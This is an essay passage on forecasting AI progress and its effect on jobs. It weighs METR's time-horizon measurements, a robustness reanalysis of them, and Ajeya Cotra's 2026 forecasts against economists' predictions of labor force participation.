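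In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At that pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

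METR's tasks may not resemble freelance jobs. A computer can check the answers to the tasks behind the 27-hour figure, while a freelancer's client may not know exactly what they want. Models did worse when METR tested their judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The moderate scenario also requires much better robotaxis and household robots, and fast progress in coding is weak evidence about either.

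### Underestimating AI progress

Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate its progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her prediction, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the figure doesn't show that her January forecast was right.

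One forecaster's mistake about coding is only a modest reason to put the probability of rapid AI progress above the median economist's 10%, and an even weaker reason to expect mass joblessness. Even if economists were certain of rapid progress, their conditional forecasts would imply labor force participation of about 55% in 2050. A much lower forecast would require economists to be wrong about how such AI would affect work, and forecasts of time horizons don't test that.

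People who underestimate AI may also picture too weak a version of the rapid scenario, which would make their conditional forecasts of participation too high. On the other hand, AI has improved quickly and unemployment hasn't risen, which mildly supports the economists' view that the economy responds slowly. The support is only mild because a slow response would look the same at this stage whether the eventual effect on jobs is small or large.
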